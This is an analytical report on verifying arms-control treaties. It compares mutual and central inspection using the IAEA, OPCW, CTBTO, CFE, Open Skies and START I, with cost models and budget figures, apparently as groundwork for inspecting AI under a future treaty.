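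IAEA staff made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 2025 to more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other places holding nuclear material, according to El Balad. The agency had reported more than 3,000 visits to over 1,300 such places in 2024. According to an agency video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025.

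The agency has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN, but many of them work on reactor safety, medicine and other matters, and only a few hundred are inspectors. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, told Nuclear Engineering International that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023. The agency counts travel and rest in those days, so inspectors spent less time than that inside the plants. The total works out to somewhat under five days per visit. Meanwhile, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by about a quarter between 2015 and 2025, and the number of places to check rose by about a tenth.

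### Planning for a whole state

For many years the IAEA planned its inspections plant by plant. It treated similar reactors alike wherever they were, so inspectors spent a great deal of time in Canada, Germany and Japan, which had large civil nuclear industries. This was easy to defend as fair, but it directed effort to the places with the most declared material, which aren't necessarily where a state is most likely to cheat.

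The agency now plans for each state as a whole. Analysts first list the ways that state could get material for a bomb. It might take spent fuel from a declared reactor and extract the plutonium in a secret plant, or enrich undeclared uranium. The analysts estimate how quickly the state could complete each route, decide which steps inspectors most need to detect, and choose visits and other checks accordingly. A country with no means of extracting plutonium might need fewer visits to its spent fuel than one with an experienced workforce and suitable equipment. If the agency has reached the broader conclusion about a state, it can check declared plants less often, because the state seems less likely to have a secret plant for processing diverted material.

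By the end of 2023 the agency had such plans for 135 states with comprehensive agreements. These states held 97% of the nuclear material under safeguards in all states with comprehensive agreements.

Russia and several other governments objected when the agency set out to extend this approach in the early 2010s. They feared that inspectors would treat states differently for political reasons, perhaps based on intelligence from unfriendly governments. Some factors in a plan are technical, such as which plants a state has, but others leave more room for judgement, such as how well the state cooperates with the agency. Inspectors might record a government as uncooperative because it argued with them about its legal rights.

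The agency replied that it would use objective factors, apply the same method to every state and add nothing to any state's legal obligations. It has since tried to make the method more uniform by using software to analyse the possible routes to a bomb and reviewing the resulting plans internally. The EU told the Board in June 2026 that it supported planning safeguards state by state to make them more efficient and effective.

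Some unequal treatment seems reasonable. If two states have the same reactor but only one could extract plutonium from its fuel, equal numbers of visits would leave the agency with unequal chances of catching a diversion in time. But the detailed analysis is confidential, so one state cannot readily check whether the agency has judged another by the same standard. Governments could compare numbers of inspections at similar plants under the old system, but now they have to rely more on the judgement of the agency's staff.

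### Choosing chemical plants and sharing seismic data

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states. Thousands of ordinary factories make chemicals that could go into weapons, or have equipment that could make such chemicals. Inspectors can't visit all of them every year, and the OPCW does not try to track every kilogram. Member states declare the plants, and OPCW staff choose which to inspect.

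Plants that make the more dangerous chemicals get closer attention. For a large group of lower-risk plants, a computer selects sites at random, weighted by what the staff know about each plant and by the need to spread inspections fairly among regions. The convention limits the number of these inspections that a country must accept each year to three plus 5% of its declared plants in this group, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 plants could therefore have up to eight inspections a year, covering at most 8% of its plants, while a country with 1,000 could have up to 20, covering at most 2%. The cap protects large chemical industries from too many visits, but it also makes a cheat in a large industry less likely to get a random visit.

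The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests instead uses a shared monitoring network. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, runs the network, which is designed to have 321 stations around the world. They record vibrations in the ground and sea and very low sounds in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes them on to the states that have signed the treaty, along with a list of detected events, so a small country can see the same recordings as the United States.

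The centre helps to tell earthquakes from explosions, but the members, not its staff, decide whether a state has broken the treaty, using their own satellites and other intelligence if they have them. This partly meets Moscow's 1961 objection to a detection system under a single administrator, because no one official controls the evidence or the verdict. The arrangement still favours states with skilled seismologists, who can do much more with the recordings. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need at least 30 votes from its 51-member executive council.

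### Many members or civil industry?

The IAEA's methods reflect both the number of states it serves and the industry it inspects. Comparing the five recognised nuclear-weapon states with other members helps to separate the two influences. All members deal with the same staff and Board, yet in 2023 the agency applied safeguards at only ten facilities in the five states, out of more than 1,300 places worldwide. The difference comes from the states' obligations rather than the number of members. The five may keep nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and chose which plants to offer for inspection, while other members have to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards.

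Stocktaking is also used because of what is being inspected. Civil operators already need to know how much fuel they have, and they can let inspectors weigh it without revealing the design of a weapon. Two parties are enough for material accounting if what they are checking is civil. Argentina and Brazil do this accounting through a joint agency, ABACC. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the two countries inspect each other in addition to receiving IAEA inspectors.

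The OPCW shows that an inspectorate with many member states can also inspect weapons. Its inspectors stayed on site to watch states destroy their declared chemical arsenals. But these states were giving up the weapons for good, so they had much less to protect than the United States and Russia did at bases with missiles ready for use.

The formulas and the concern with equal treatment owe more to the number of members. Two governments can write a protocol around particular bases and factories, as Washington and Moscow did for Votkinsk and Magna. A treaty open to nearly every country needs rules that also fit states whose industries the drafters know little about. The number of members also makes the Board's vote important, because if all 35 had to agree, any one of them could block a finding against itself or a friendly state.

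A standing staff can also keep working when one member drops out. After Russia suspended New START, no inspections took place under that treaty. North Korea has admitted no IAEA inspectors since April 2009, but the agency has kept inspecting in other countries. It also watches North Korea's nuclear sites by satellite and keeps equipment and trained inspectors ready in case the country lets them back in.

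## Whether more parties require a central inspectorate

A treaty with many parties does not necessarily need a central inspectorate. About thirty states inspected one another's armies for years under a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and they had no international inspectors. But the IAEA inspects on behalf of roughly 190 states, and it is hard to imagine those states doing the job themselves. Japan, for example, would have to receive teams from Brazil, Indonesia, Norway and all the rest, and send its own teams to each.

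### Four ways a treaty can grow

Adding parties to a treaty increases the number of states and pairs of states, and usually the number of sites and the variety of members. Each of these changes affects verification differently.

Each new party adds a government that has to ratify the treaty, train officials and agree to any change in the rules. The number of inspecting relationships grows much faster if every party inspects every other. Each of the n parties then has n − 1 others to visit, which makes n(n − 1) relationships. A central body needs only n, one with each party.

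| Parties | Relationships if every party inspects every other | Relationships with a central body |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 | 870 | 30 |
| 190 | 35,910 | 190 |

The number of sites depends mostly on what the treaty covers. The INF Treaty began with only two parties, yet American and Soviet teams went to 161 sites under it. A state with no nuclear industry adds almost nothing to the IAEA's work when it joins.

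A treaty with varied members may need to cover more subjects as well as set more general rules. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal treat the number of states and the inequalities among them as one variable, and expect agreements among larger, more mixed groups to cover more subjects. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered civil nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

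The number of pairs can overstate how much inspection a treaty requires. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites and the parties want inspectors to visit a tenth of them each year. That takes 100 visits whether two states have 500 sites each or fifty states have 20 each. The fifty states form 2,450 pairs of inspecting and inspected states, but almost all of these pairs would go unused in any one year.

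The number of visits rises steeply only if each state insists on carrying out its own inspections. If each of the fifty sent its own team to a tenth of everyone else's sites, it would make 98 visits a year, and together they would make 4,900. A country with 20 sites would receive 98 teams. This burden comes at least as much from the parties' unwillingness to rely on one another's reports as from the number of parties.

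### The argument for a central body

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that two parties can manage mutual inspection but that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. Spelled out and put a little more strongly, the argument runs:

1. When parties inspect each other, the number of inspecting relationships grows with the number of pairs.
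2. Beyond some size, states cannot coordinate that many relationships.
3. A central body avoids the problem, because each state deals only with that body.
4. So a treaty with many parties needs a central body to inspect.

An older version appears in *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968), a book that grew out of a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Wainhouse and colleagues thought that states could inspect each other with national teams while there were few participants, but that at some point there would be too many teams. They did not say where that point lay, but they suggested three ways to delay it. States on the same side could send joint teams, or each could specialise in one kind of inspection, such as inspecting missile factories, or each could take responsibility for particular countries. The last two would require a state to rely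 entirely on an ally's inspectors for part of the evidence, and they doubted that states would be ready to specialise in this way at the start. All three depend on the parties falling into opposing sides whose members share what they learn.

Koremenos and colleagues reach a similar prediction from game theory. Two states that deal with each other year after year can keep a bargain by reciprocity, since each knows that the other will answer cheating in kind. In a large group, this threat may be too weak unless every state punishes violations, even those that did not harm it. Every state then has to know about each violation, and it takes a lot of effort for all the members to keep each other informed. A central office that collects and distributes reports can do this with less effort. It can also replace many separate negotiations and stop states from duplicating each other's work.

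That is a good argument for a clearing house, but not for an inspectorate. One of their examples is the International Coffee Organization, which relied on importing countries to report the coffee that exporters had shipped, and then compiled those reports. An arms treaty could work the same way, with national teams making the visits and a small office circulating their reports.

The evidence for the prediction is also thin. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, reviewed eight case studies on subjects such as trade, aviation and the treatment of prisoners of war. Two supported the claim that a larger number of participants leads to more centralisation, and the other six did not test it. None concerned arms inspection. *Rational Design* also warns that "more centralization is not always better". States that agreed rules on prisoners of war, for instance, did no more than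 bargain together and set common standards.

Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, starts from who can notice a violation. If a country breaks a trade agreement, exporters abroad lose sales and complain to their governments, which can bring a case. The World Trade Organization therefore needs no inspectors to find violations, even though it has more than 160 members. States threatened by a secret arsenal get no such warning, so their governments have to look for it, either by monitoring each other or by paying a treaty body to do so. Dai expects the treaty body to become the more efficient choice as membership grows. On this account, the number of parties matters only if the subject of the treaty makes inspection necessary.

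States may not create a central inspectorate even when they seem to need one. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectorate. The United States rejected a proposed verification protocol. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006) attributes American resistance to such intrusive verification partly to worries about trade secrets and national security.

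States also choose how many partners to have, which is a further complication. Koremenos and colleagues expected them to keep membership small where the temptation to cheat was strong, but all three case studies that tested this prediction went against it. Their reasoning was partly that punishing one cheat can force the honest members to suspend their cooperation with each other. If the prediction were right, two-party treaties would tend to cover the most dangerous matters, and rivals might want their own inspectors for those matters regardless of the number of parties.

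States that join a demanding treaty tend to be the ones willing to comply with it. Governments unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons have generally stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of signing it and cheating, although Iraq was an exception. The IAEA probably deals with a more willing set of states than an inspectorate would if it had to cover everyone, so its record is weaker evidence than it seems of how a central body would cope with determined rivals.

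### Ninety-nine ways of checking

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, has a database of 128 arms control agreements. Two teams at a workshop in April 2026 used it to study 99 verification mechanisms (separate provisions for checking compliance) from agreements made between 1959 and 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) sorted the mechanisms by who inspects. The table shows their results for multiparty agreements as counts, converted from their percentages.

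| Who inspects | Mechanisms in two-party agreements | Mechanisms in multiparty agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 | 20 |
| A body created by the treaty | 3 (with the row below) | 10 |
| An existing outside body | (included above) | 8 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

International bodies carry out 47% of the verification mechanisms in multiparty agreements and 5% of those in two-party agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as strong precedent for giving a multiparty AI treaty its own inspectorate. But the same table shows that the parties to multiparty agreements did slightly more of the inspecting than all the international bodies combined, and Chennery and colleagues found that mutual inspection was the most common model in every period. These findings suggest that having many parties does not rule out mutual inspection.

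The figures can't show where mutual inspection stops working, because they group agreements among three states with those among 190 as multiparty. They also contain less independent evidence than 99 cases would suggest. One treaty may supply many mechanisms, as START I could with its dozen kinds of inspection and exhibition, and its drafters did not decide separately for each mechanism who should inspect. Many of the best-known two-party treaties involve the same two governments, so the 58 two-party cases partly reflect a single relationship. Chennery and colleagues say the mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues say 33.

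Neither team controls for what the treaties cover. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international bodies use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of parties that inspect each other. This is largely because of the IAEA's cameras and seals, which suit civil plants where material stays in storage for years. A navy would be much less willing to allow a permanent camera in a submarine base, whether the United States or the IAEA operated it. Chennery and colleagues likewise find that international inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while parties inspecting each other look more closely at individual items. That difference could reflect the number of parties, but one would also expect it if international inspectors mainly check industrial sites and parties inspecting each other count missiles.

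International bodies also run nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the data, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues suggest that this is because an accusation needs the backing of a credible institution. That is plausible, but the data cover rights that exist on paper, and parties have seldom used their right to request a challenge inspection.

A treaty with many parties can still protect its members' satellites from interference. Article XV of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had about thirty parties, bans both concealment and interference with national technical means, and it even covers "multinational" technical means. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses in their data against such interference, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-party agreements. That finding looks wrong, or at least incomplete.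 Perhaps the data omit the European treaty or code it differently.

### Thirty armies and no inspectorate

As the Cold War ended, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it in November 1990. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996) lists 30 states, because the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had since broken up.

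Thirty parties could have formed 870 pairs of inspector and host. The drafters kept the number of visits well below that by setting a quota for each host. Each state listed its military units and storage sites, and once the main reductions were over, it had to accept routine inspections each year equal to 15% of the entries on its list. A state with 100 entries had to admit 15 teams, whether it had one treaty partner or 29. No single partner could carry out more than half of these inspections. A smaller quota covered challenge inspections outside the declared sites, which the host could refuse.

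Fifteen visits were too few for each of NATO's 16 members to have one, so the allies pooled them. A committee at NATO headquarters shared out the visits and kept the allies from sending two teams to the same place at once. Officers from several countries could travel in one team, and the allies put their findings into a common database. They also agreed not to use visits on each other. The arrangement closely resembled the joint teams that Wainhouse and colleagues had described more than twenty years earlier.

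It was also possible only because there were two sides. The treaty text placed every party in one of two groups and gave the groups equal ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks each. If each of the 16 western states had inspected each of the 14 eastern ones and vice versa, there would have been 448 inspection relationships, compared with 870 if all 30 states had inspected one another. NATO's pooling also made its 16 members act much more like one party. In its original design, CFE was closer to a two-party treaty than its membership suggests.

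The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took effect, and its former members no longer had a common headquarters or many common interests. They could inspect states in their own group under a separate provision, and some of their officers joined NATO's inspection teams. By 2004 six of them had joined NATO while formally remaining in the treaty's eastern group. Mutual inspection continued through these changes, but with help from a permanent NATO staff, which did much of the coordination that advocates of a central inspectorate assume only an inspectorate can do.

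The treaty failed largely because of political disputes rather than the difficulty of arranging visits. In 1999 the parties agreed on a new version that replaced the limits on two groups of countries with limits on each country. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew forces from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia objected to the delay and to NATO's expansion. In December 2007 Russia stopped exchanging information and admitting inspectors. The other parties continued to do both with each other, but most of them had chiefly wanted to monitor Russia's army. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their participation.

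Russia would have had the same reasons to leave the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) even if the treaty had a central inspectorate. CFE shows that a large treaty without an inspectorate can keep working after a member leaves.

Lippert compared conventional arms control agreements made since the First World War and found that an agreement's success was only weakly related to how much authority the parties had delegated overall, but strongly related to the presence of outside states or international organisations. Outsiders may have helped, but parties that already intend to comply may also be more willing to invite them.

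Antarctica is an example of mutual inspection without opposing blocs. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the 29 states that now share in running the continent may send observers to any station at any time. They have no inspectorate. But the treaty bans military bases there, so these states have much less to hide in Antarctica than they do about missiles or tanks.

### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies revived Eisenhower's 1955 proposal on a larger scale. Krass lists 27 signatories in 1992, and the treaty had 34 parties by the time the United States withdrew in 2020. Parties could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it with cameras of an agreed quality. Officers from the host country travelled on the plane, and the host could insist on supplying it.

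Here too, the quota set how many flights each host had to accept. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, Russia and Belarus 42 between them, and Portugal two. The parties met each year to divide up the flights, since far more of them wanted to fly over Russia than over Portugal. National crews did the flying, but any party could obtain copies of the pictures from any flight, so a country with no observation aircraft could study the same evidence as its larger neighbours.

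Coordination sometimes broke down. The annual division of flights required everyone's agreement, and in 2018 a dispute between Georgia and Russia blocked it. Routine flights stopped for the whole year, even between countries outside the dispute. This is the best evidence here that having many parties makes mutual inspection hard to coordinate. But the failure came from the unanimity rule, and a central inspectorate that needed unanimous approval for its yearly plan could fail in the same way. The IAEA's Board avoids this problem by voting.

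The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share their pictures with Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. Its concern was reasonable, and it could hardly arise in a two-party treaty, because both parties lose their inspection rights when one leaves. A state that leaves a large treaty may still learn about its rivals through its friends. The other 32 parties stayed in the treaty, though they could no longer fly over the United States or Russia.

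### START I after the Soviet Union

CFE and Open Skies had many parties from the beginning, so they can't show what happens when an existing system gains more. START I is a closer test because it went from two parties to five while the missiles, bases and inspection rules stayed the same. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992, all four became parties alongside the United States through a protocol signed in Lisbon.

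Miasnikov (2003) points out in *U.S.-Russian Bilateral Arms Control Regime* that START I and the INF Treaty both became multilateral after the Soviet Union broke up, although their verification procedures had been adopted bilaterally. The parties kept those procedures under the Lisbon protocol and did not create a central inspectorate. The protocol required the four successor states to arrange among themselves for verification to work the same way across all their territories. American inspectors now dealt with four host governments, and the successors took over the Soviet Union's rights to inspect the United States. Five parties can form 20 inspecting relationships, but the four successors did not inspect each other under START I, which left at most eight.

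The joint commission changed more than the inspections did. In the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, two delegations had settled problems in private. Five governments now had a claim to take part, and the Lisbon protocol left them to work out the terms. In the INF Treaty's commission, the successor states found a practical way to limit the number of participants. Six of them had sites open to inspection, but Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had only one each, and with the others' agreement they stayed away from the commission's meetings and took no part in inspections. Their absence mattered little because a state with one site added almost nothing to the work.

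The extra parties delayed START I, which took effect on 5 December 1994, more than three years after the signing. Russia had refused to complete ratification until the other three successors joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and Ukraine did so only that day. A two-party treaty can also stall, as SALT II did, but each side has only one other government to wait for.

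This suggests that going from two parties to five need not change who inspects, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because the number of opposing sides stayed the same. The four successor states had all inherited their bases, records and trained officers from the Soviet Union. Three of them were giving up their nuclear weapons, and the last of those warheads had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. New START, which the United States and Russia negotiated later, had only those two parties.

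A treaty among five rival nuclear powers would be a much harder test. Miasnikov asked whether the parties should inspect each other or set up an international organisation to do it if Britain, China and France joined the United States and Russia in reducing their weapons. He also noted how unequal their satellites and other technical means of verification were. Britain and France might share their findings with the United States, but China and Russia might not rely on each other's.

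New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If five powers each demanded 18 visits to each of the others, every host would receive 72 a year. If each host still received only 18, each of the other powers could make four or five of those visits, too few to learn much unless it could rely on what the others had found. Joint teams would help allies, and shared reports would help parties that believed them. If the powers would accept neither joint teams nor shared reports, a central inspectorate could be worth having even with only five members, as long as they trusted its staff more than they trusted each other.

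## What verification costs and who pays

Inspection visits are often one of the cheaper parts of verification. If five nuclear powers each made 18 visits a year to each of the others, they would make 360 visits in total. Krass, who collected official cost estimates in 1996, puts an American inspection of a missile base in a Warsaw Pact country at about $60,000. At that price, the 360 visits would cost about $22 million a year, whereas a single large spy satellite cost at least a billion dollars. Governments also pay to watch each other from outside and to host each other's inspectors. If they set up an inspectorate, they have to pay for its offices and permanent staff however few inspections it makes.

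### Satellites as a free good

During the Cold War, American officials treated national technical means (NTM) as a "free good" for arms control. The United States needed satellites, antennas and seismographs to follow Soviet forces and warn of an attack, and would have bought them without any treaty. Analysts could check the SALT limits by counting silos in photographs the military wanted anyway.

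This reasoning weakens as the number of treaties grows and the military threat shrinks. In 1995 a senior CIA official told Congress that the intelligence agencies had cut the resources they devoted to Russia's military, but that the government was still asking them as many questions about strategic weapons, including questions about treaties. Some of the cost of answering those questions arguably belonged to arms control.

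Nobody outside the US intelligence agencies knows how much they spend on monitoring arms control treaties, because they have refused to estimate the amount or to share any estimate they have made. Krass made a rough estimate from their budgets. The office that ran the satellites spent about $7 billion a year, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, spent about $3.5 billion. A much smaller office processed the images. Krass assumed that arms control took at most a tenth of these budgets, or about $1 billion a year in mid-1990s dollars for all US treaties together. Because the tenth is an assumption, the figure is good only to an order of magnitude. Krass thought that inspections and other cooperative measures cost the United States roughly the same amount.

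Whether to count this billion depends on who is deciding. A government that already owns satellites should count only the extra cost of using them to check a new treaty, which can be small. Because the INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile, satellites could photograph the old bases less often than if some of the missiles had remained legal. They also photographed Russia's SS-25 bases six times a year. A state without satellites would have to pay the full price of acquiring them. Two-party verification is therefore cheapest for states that already spend heavily on spying on each other.

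### What inspections cost

The INF Treaty produced the first solid figures for the cost of inspections, which was lower than officials had expected. The table compares the Congressional Budget Office's 1990 forecasts with three later estimates, the first two from the General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress, and the third from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre. All the figures are for the United States alone.

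| Cost | Forecast in 1990 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections, 1991–2001 | $10–20 million | $7.5 million (1991 study) |
| Permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna, each year | $30–50 million | $12.4 million (1989 dollars) |
| All monitoring over 13 years | $641–1,216 million | $490 million (1992 study) |

Krass states a price year only for the permanent monitoring. The other figures are presumably in dollars from about the year of each study. The $7.5 million would pay for 125 visits at $60,000 each, the number the treaty still allowed the United States after May 1991.

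Permanent monitoring cost roughly ten times as much each year as a full quota of short-notice visits, and Krass doubted that the added benefit justified the expense. The 185 American short-notice visits would come to about $11 million, or 2% of the $490 million total, and thirteen years of permanent monitoring to about $160 million, or a third. The rest presumably went on other kinds of inspection, receiving Soviet teams and running the American inspection agency. These shares are rough because they combine estimates from different studies.

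Hosting an inspection generally costs more than conducting one. Before a team arrives, the base has to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, and its officers assume that most of the visitors are trained intelligence personnel. The estimates leave out some of this work, along with the FBI's counterintelligence work and the committees that judged the results. They also leave out the salaries of military inspectors, because the accountants treated their labor as free. Krass suggests that such hidden costs typically add a few percent, which seems low for an agency that consisted largely of military inspectors.

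Even so, the treaty probably saved money. The General Accounting Office estimated that getting rid of the missiles saved $219 million in 1988 and $240 million in 1989, so two years of savings nearly paid for thirteen years of monitoring. Destroying the American missiles cost another $128 million.

Inspections under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) were cheaper still. The United States spent $60.2 million on the treaty in fiscal year 1992 and $38.5 million in 1993, but those totals included the cost of destroying equipment. For 1994 the auditors projected $10.4 million for inspecting and escorting, and the inspection agency later put its own CFE expenses that year at $8.6 million. None of these figures appear to be adjusted for inflation.

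The cost was low for several reasons. The treaty covered only American bases in Europe, and its quotas and NATO's pooling of visits kept the number of American inspections down. When a country destroyed tanks, inspectors came at the beginning and the end instead of watching throughout. Soldiers without specialist training could do the work, which is unlikely to be true of AI inspections, and their salaries were again not counted. The auditors still criticized the practice of flying teams on military aircraft instead of commercial ones, which had added about $3 million.

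### The budgets of three inspectorates

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million of the agency's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. This pays for its more than 275 inspectors, as well as laboratories, cameras, software, analysts and the training of national officials. The OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the test-ban organisation has $80.6 million plus €58.7 million for 2026, or $139.3 million at the one-to-one exchange rate it uses for budgeting.

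| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | €171.4 million | €82.9 million (verification €33.2 million) | $139.3 million |
| States | 190 | 193 | 187 |
| Cost per state | €900,000 | €430,000 (verification €172,000) | $745,000 |
| Cost per site | €120,000 for each place holding nuclear material | €158,000 of verification spending for each planned industrial inspection | $434,000 for each planned station |

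The third row shows the average cost per state, which is not the cost of adding a state. If 40 countries with no nuclear industry left the IAEA, its average cost per state would rise from about €900,000 to €1.14 million, although its inspectors would have about as much work as before. The CTBTO's stations monitor the whole world whether 100 or 187 states have signed the treaty, so each new signatory lowers the network's average cost per state.

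Cost per site is not a much better measure, because it averages a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium with a small laboratory. The OPCW's verification money also covers old and abandoned chemical weapons, so an industrial inspection costs less than €158,000. The CTBTO does not yet carry out inspections. None of the three budgets includes what companies and national offices spend preparing for inspectors, and none includes all voluntary donations. For 2026, the IAEA lists €159.4 million of work across all its programmes that its regular budget does not fund.

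Dividing the IAEA's verification budget by its roughly 3,000 visits a year gives about €57,000 a visit, which is close to the $60,000 cost of an INF inspection only by coincidence. The IAEA figure includes salaries, laboratories and the analysis in Vienna, while the American figure excludes military salaries and is 35 years old.

A better comparison is between whole systems. Monitoring the INF Treaty cost the United States $490 million over thirteen years, an average of about $38 million a year. The OPCW's annual verification budget for 193 states is about the same in cash terms, but the American cost is much larger after adjusting for inflation since 1992. Part of the difference arises because the INF total includes costs to the American army and air force as hosts. But two parties that want to watch each other's missile factories around the clock can easily spend more than a large organisation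 that inspects a sample of chemical plants.

### Where an inspectorate becomes cheaper

To isolate the effect of the number of parties on cost, suppose every inspection costs $60,000 and each party inspects every other party ten times a year. Each inspecting relationship then costs $600,000 a year, and n parties have n(n − 1) such relationships. Alternatively, an inspectorate that costs $20 million a year to run could inspect each party ten times a year.

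mutual inspection = $0.6 million × n × (n − 1)

inspectorate = $20 million + $0.6 million × n

The $20 million is an assumption, and the $60,000 comes from one treaty in the early 1990s, so the pattern in the results matters more than the amounts. The last column of the table shows a third arrangement, in which the parties inspect each other but each host accepts only ten visits a year in total.

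| Parties | Mutual inspection, ten visits per relationship | Inspectorate, ten visits per party | Mutual inspection, quota of ten visits per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.2 million | $21.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 6 | $18 million | $23.6 million | $3.6 million |
| 7 | $25.2 million | $24.2 million | $4.2 million |
| 30 | $522 million | $38 million | $18 million |

Without a quota, the inspectorate becomes cheaper at about seven parties. If F is its fixed cost in millions of dollars, the two costs are equal when

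n = 1 + √(1 + F/0.6)

The crossing point, the number of parties at which the inspectorate becomes cheaper, moves slowly because it grows roughly with the square root of the fixed cost. The OPCW has budgeted €47.5 million for 2026 for administration, international cooperation and other costs outside verification. A fixed cost of $47.5 million puts the crossing point at about ten parties. Counting the host's expenses lowers it. If hosting costs as much as inspecting, each visit costs $120,000 and the inspectorate becomes cheaper between five and six parties.

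However, the first two arrangements do not provide the same amount of inspection. With thirty parties and no quota, each host receives 290 visits a year from the others, compared with ten from the inspectorate. Mutual inspection costs more in this case because it involves 29 times as many visits. Under a quota, as in CFE, each host receives as many visits as it would from an inspectorate, and mutual inspection is $20 million cheaper at any number of parties. In this model, therefore, an inspectorate is cheaper only if each party insists on its own visits.

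The model leaves out an expense that could bring back the crossing point. States that inspect each other must each train inspectors and keep an office to send them out, which duplicates much of the spending. If each party spent an extra $1 million a year on this, twenty parties would spend $20 million, which equals the inspectorate's fixed cost. With more than twenty parties, the inspectorate would be cheaper even under a quota. Small states could avoid the expense by joining their allies' teams.

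### Who pays

When two parties inspect each other, each mostly pays for its own inspectors, escorts and base preparations, largely out of its defence budget. Their costs can differ. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, but the Soviet Union did so without outside help. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States helped its successor states pay to eliminate nuclear and chemical weapons, because it wanted the weapons gone and some of the new governments could not afford the work.

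An inspectorate spreads the cost of verification among its members. The OPCW expects to raise €80 million of its 2026 spending from assessed contributions, which are compulsory and set so that rich countries pay most. A country with no chemical industry helps pay for inspections of other countries' factories and gets some assurance that it could not have bought alone. The CTBTO's signatories pay less than a million dollars each on average for a worldwide network that costs $139 million a year.

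As an exception, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to reimburse the OPCW for verifying their chemical weapons and former weapons plants, so the cost falls on the states that built them. The declared arsenals are now gone, so the OPCW expects only about €250,000 from these reimbursements in 2026.

### Flat budgets and late payments

The IAEA's staff proposed a 2026–2027 budget that would rise with prices. Member states instead agreed to keep it at its 2025 level in euros, cutting €51 million from the proposal over the two years. Meanwhile, the agency's work is growing, as it has to prepare safeguards for a large plutonium fuel factory in Japan and for plants in Finland and Sweden that will seal and bury spent fuel. In a statement on the 2027 budget, the EU (2026) said that repeated budgets of this kind "entail real cuts" and could not continue without affecting the agency's work,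 but accepted the figures for the sake of consensus.

This budget pressure dates back to at least the 1980s. Krass noted in 1996 that funding for safeguards had been essentially level since 1984, although the number of plants and the amount of nuclear material had risen steadily. According to an IAEA brochure, the amount of material grew by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018, and the budget again did not keep pace. The agency has responded partly by replacing some visits with equipment and by planning for each state as a whole. A flat budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean that inspectors miss more, but it does give the agency a financial reason to prefer the cheaper method.

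At the OPCW, the effect shows in the number of inspections. Before the pandemic, the organisation normally carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). It carried out 200 in 2025, and its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, that 241 would have been possible in 2026 without a larger budget. The OPCW's head warned in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent inspectors from completing even the 210 planned for 2026.

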